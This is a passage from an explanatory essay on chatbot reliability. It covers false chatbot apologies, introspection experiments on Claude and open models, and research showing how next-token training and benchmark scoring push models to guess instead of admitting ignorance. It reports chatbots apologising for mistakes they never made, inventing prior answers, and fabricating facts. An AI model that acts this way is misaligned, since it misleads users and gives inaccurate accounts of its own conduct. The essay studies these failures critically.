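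Shane concluded that all such apologies are improvisation, in which the chatbot builds on whatever the user has just said, and that any apology or "self-reflection" from a chatbot is meaningless. The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) had already reached a similar view in *Chatbot apologies*. They argue that a serious apology needs someone who can take responsibility and commit to doing better, and that chatbots can do neither. In October 2024 they had opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that its answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was sorry to hear it and asked what the topic had been. This reply was more careful than ChatGPT's about the radishes, because Copilot did not invent the earlier answer.

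Magnus and colleagues also say that a chatbot's apologies would be informative if it apologized more for worse mistakes, or refused to apologize when it had made none. Shane's experiments in effect tested whether ChatGPT would refuse, and in every case she reports, it apologized for a mistake it hadn't made.

Shane added that ChatGPT's promise about radishes would have no effect on later conversations, with her or with anyone else. Some chatbots can now use feedback from one conversation in later ones. In July 2026 Willison told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to hand coding tasks to cheaper models. Claude Code saved the instruction in a memory file for the project, along with the reason for it and notes on applying it. Software can give the model a file like this in later sessions.

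Shane's claim still holds for other people's conversations, since a note in one user's files doesn't change the answer a stranger gets about radishes. It also holds whenever a chatbot makes a promise but saves nothing. Later behavior changes because of the saved note, and a user can check for that without judging how sincere the apology sounds. A memory of past chats could also help in the giraffe case, because the chatbot could check the accusation against it.

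### Can a model report what is going on inside it?

Researchers can check a model's report about its own internal state only if they know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created a known state by manipulating the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which first published the experiments in 2025.

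For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked about that word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a pattern of numbers associated with the word, such as "dust". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word and name the concept correctly. The first requirement ensured that it couldn't infer the answer from its own output.

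At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it replied that it detected no injected thought and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey warns that even a successful reply may contain invented detail, such as a description of how the thought felt.

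Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the apologies Shane describes, because it concerns the model's past conduct. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the model's internal state as well as the text. The model's answer after the injection was wrong, since Lindsey had supplied the word both times.

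Follow-up work found the effect in other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected injections at modest rates without false alarms. The base model claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. The ability appeared after further training on pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a chatbot to refuse may therefore also make it deny things about itself that it could have reported correctly.

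It is less clear what the models are detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model toward some concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have registered only that something was unusual. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) raises a simpler worry that an injection may just make small models more likely to answer "yes". Its control questions include whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

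Even with these doubts, "meaningless" is too strong a word for self-reports in general. Opus 4.1's reports of injected concepts depended on whether researchers had injected one, and ChatGPT's confidence in a sketch was related to whether it had guessed correctly. Shane's word does suit an apology that a chatbot will produce whether or not it did anything wrong, as well as the explanations that come with it. The injection experiments give little reason to trust those explanations more than the apology.

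In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. At the best setting, the released base model was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the activations could find the sentence 99.1 percent of the time. The classifier had already reached 98.3 percent early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing, and it beat chance even on networks with random, untrained weights. The location of the disturbance was thus very easy to recover. A model can pick up a signal like that without having any access to how it arrived at an answer, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT can tell a gardener where its advice about radishes came from.

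## Whether training to predict text explains the falsehoods

In the 2025 interview with Scientific American, Shane attributed the made-up facts to the way companies train language models. She said a model's goal during training is "to sound correct and be probable", and that nothing fundamental ties this goal to accuracy, or to finding the right source and quoting it exactly. She concluded that generative AI is a bad choice wherever a correct answer is important.

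The parts of this argument need separate tests, because a training goal unrelated to accuracy could still produce mostly accurate answers, and someone who checks unreliable answers can still find them useful.

### The training objective

As a formula, the average penalty that training lowers is:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the text, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the model's probability for the second token given the first. The formula has no term for truth, so if someone replaced "Neil Armstrong" with "Buzz Aldrin" throughout the training text, it would favor the wrong name.

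Mathematical work on hallucination has the same gap. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a framework in which a "fact" is any statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model learns from. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, regardless of whether Wikipedia is right.

Shane is correct about the objective, but it doesn't follow that the answers will be false. A model can't predict a chemistry textbook well without learning a lot of chemistry. If thousands of pages give Einstein's birthday, the model lowers its penalty by putting most of the probability on the right date. Shane herself allowed for some of this when she told Scientific American that a chatbot today would struggle to write a unique pickup line because it would have memorized so many from the internet.

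### Why rare facts go wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a base model should be expected to state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors, and that the rate depends on how many facts are rare in that text. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues' main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from a person's name the way it can guess the plural of a word it has never seen. They show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

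The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how often a question will concern a birthday that never appeared there. For such a question, 364 of the 365 dates the model could give are wrong.

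A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". But that would make it a poor predictor of text, since the people who write about birthdays usually know them. The result for birthdays is roughly:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − δ

The full version subtracts further terms that shrink as the training text and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The quantity δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things happen. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance of rain. Training on text pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. A base model that never made an error would therefore have to be badly calibrated.

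Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that errors come from "autocomplete". They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that their proof doesn't depend on the order in which a model produces its words. They attribute the errors to fitting the model to the distribution of text. This is a fair correction to anyone who blames word-by-word generation, but most of Shane's explanation still holds, because she uses "probable" to mean fitting that distribution.

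The paper includes small tests much like hers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

The details of Shane's posts are rare facts too, which would explain why Bing chat often got the gist of a post right and the details wrong. Some of her other results need a different explanation. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is not an obscure fact, but DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. ChatGPT's trouble with tic-tac-toe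 and ASCII art looks more like DeepSeek-V3's counting error. The spotless giraffe is closer to what the paper calls distribution shift, in which the question is unlike anything common in the training data.

### Why models keep guessing

After the first stage of training, a company could teach its model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

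A model might have a 10 percent chance of guessing the right answer to a question. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

| Scoring of wrong answers | Expected score for a guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Three points off | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 | 0 |

If a test gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, a model that guesses on 1,000 questions with a 10 percent chance of being right on each will score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements. A more honest model that answers "I don't know" each time will score zero and rank below it. If each wrong answer loses three points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

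If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than t. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They doubt that a few special tests for hallucination would be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

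The firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar complaint when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that takes off points for wrong answers. It added that a wrong attempt does less harm in some other work, such as coding a new feature.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which strategy scores best. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from companies trying to raise test scores. Their argument is also convenient for an AI company because it shifts some of the blame to the people who write the tests, although companies choose what to train for. The same incentive to guess applies to chatbots connected to search when the search finds no clear answer.

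### Training on answers that a program can check

Companies now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the company adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This training aims to maximize the average mark, which depends on whether the answers are correct.

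Shane's claim that nothing fundamental ties training to accuracy holds for text prediction, which was the relevant stage for galactica-base. It no longer holds for every stage of training a current chatbot. In mathematics and programming, training is tied directly to correctness.

It is weaker for facts such as an obscure person's birthday, because no program can mark the answer unless somebody has already given it the date, and skill at algebra doesn't supply a missing fact. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, the training also rewards guessing, just as the tests do. Such training could make a model better at algebra but more willing to make up a birthday. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training with rewards made it less so.

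A company could instead take off points for wrong answers. It could also reward exact quotation, at least when the source is available, because a program can easily check whether a sentence appears on a page. Shane's complaint about quotation is therefore as much about what companies have chosen to train for as about what training can do.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" is a better description. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rates as 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. The newest figures, from November 17, are 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*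 (2026).

These are not the shares of all answers that were false. The guessing rate leaves out every question that the model got right:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 51 percent, so it was wrong on about 19 percent of all questions (0.51 × 37). Argon answered 50 percent correctly and had a guessing rate of 15 percent, so it was wrong on about 7.5 percent. The firm's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was almost the same for both (43 for Astra and 42 for Argon). A user who wants as many right answers as possible might prefer Astra, while one who can't check the answers might prefer Argon.

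Argon's 15 percent and its later 4 percent come from different versions of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the drop doesn't show that the model improved.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. But a cautious model can still know a lot. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with an overall score of 54, which requires getting more than half of the questions right.

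All these models began by learning to predict text, yet the highest rate is nearly fifteen times the lowest, so that shared training can't explain the difference. Text prediction gives a base model a tendency to make things up, but how often the finished chatbot does so depends heavily on what the company does afterward. Shane's argument therefore explains where the falsehoods come from better than it explains how many a particular chatbot will produce.

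Readers should also check what a company means by a "hallucination rate". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2 percent, then as 2 percent within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51 percent, which is so much higher that it can't be measuring the same thing.

### The chatbot as a learned character

Anthropic's 2026 account of chatbots, called the persona selection model, partly agrees with Shane's talk of roles. In this account, a model learns to portray many characters as it learns to predict text, because text is full of people and fictional beings who speak in their own ways. Further training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and users then talk to that character.

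Some roles are more reliable than others, although Shane's phrase for Bing chat, "only playing the role", suggests that a role can't be reliable. The role of a good reference librarian, for example, includes saying "I couldn't find it". If further training can select and refine a character, a company can try to give it that habit, which would fit the variation in guessing rates.

Playing a better character helps a model only up to a point. A model that plays a careful toxicologist may express uncertainty more often, but it still needs knowledge of toxicology to answer correctly.

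### When to use a chatbot

Shane advises against using generative AI where correctness matters, but her own examples are less strict. In the same interview she called drug discovery a success for AI. Researchers in that field use more specialized programs to propose promising combinations, then test them in the laboratory. Correctness matters a great deal in a drug, but researchers establish it through those tests. She also accepted voicemail transcription, where a few wrong words do little harm and the listener can always play the message.

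Shane told Marketplace in 2023 that chatbots were most useful for making suggestions to someone who knew not to trust them. For instance, a customer service program could propose replies, and the agent could click on one that sounded good. This is a weaker check than a laboratory test. An agent who is in a hurry or doesn't know the answer may approve a reply because it reads well.

The examples suggest a better rule than the one Shane stated. A chatbot can be useful for work that has to be correct if something else reliably catches its mistakes and checking takes less effort than doing the work without the chatbot.

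Machine-checked proofs about software are a strong case for this version. Suppose a chatbot writes a proof that a piece of software has some security property. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If the chatbot writes a plausible but invalid step, the checker rejects the proof, however confident the chatbot sounded. The mistake only wastes some computing time.

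The checker still requires human judgment, because it confirms only the property that someone has written down. A proof might cover only memory errors, for instance, and only for inputs up to a set size. Even so, the purpose of this work is correctness, and Shane's advice, taken literally, would have ruled it out.

Asking a chatbot whether a plant is poisonous to a dog is almost the opposite case. Scientific American's interviewer raised the example, and Shane agreed that people shouldn't do it. She mentioned toxicologists who had called specific AI advice dangerous, and AI-generated guides to mushroom hunting. A chatbot may well be right about common hazards such as chocolate, because so many pages mention them. But the owner can't tell from the answer whether their plant is a common case or a rare one. To check, they have to look the plant up in a reliable source, which they could have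 done in the first place. If they don't check, they may discover that the answer was wrong only when the dog is ill.

The scoring formula suggests how cautious a chatbot should be. If wrongly calling a plant safe does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the chatbot should answer "safe" only when its confidence is above 99 percent. For a pub quiz, 10 percent confidence might be enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm would be impractical in tests, because the harm depends on the user and the task. The same problem often arises when people use a chatbot, because they may not say what they plan to do with the answer.

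People also need a warning that they will remember. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) argued that giving this blunt warning mattered more than debating terminology. Willison agreed that "lie" wrongly implies intent, but thought that a long explanation of why "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are also flawed would help nobody. New users were being misled about facts, and Willison considered this more urgent than correcting their ideas about machine minds.

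"Lie" is blunt, but it suggests that the chatbot has the right answer and is hiding it, so a user might ask whether it is telling the truth. Shane's "SIP" experiment shows how little asking can achieve. Her own word, "fabrication", is almost as blunt and less likely to cause this mistake.

Willison didn't want to scare people away, and said it felt unethical not to help others learn to use such powerful tools. Examples from the preceding weeks included a command to convert a log into another format and a prototype for selecting rows in a table. A user could test both by running them.
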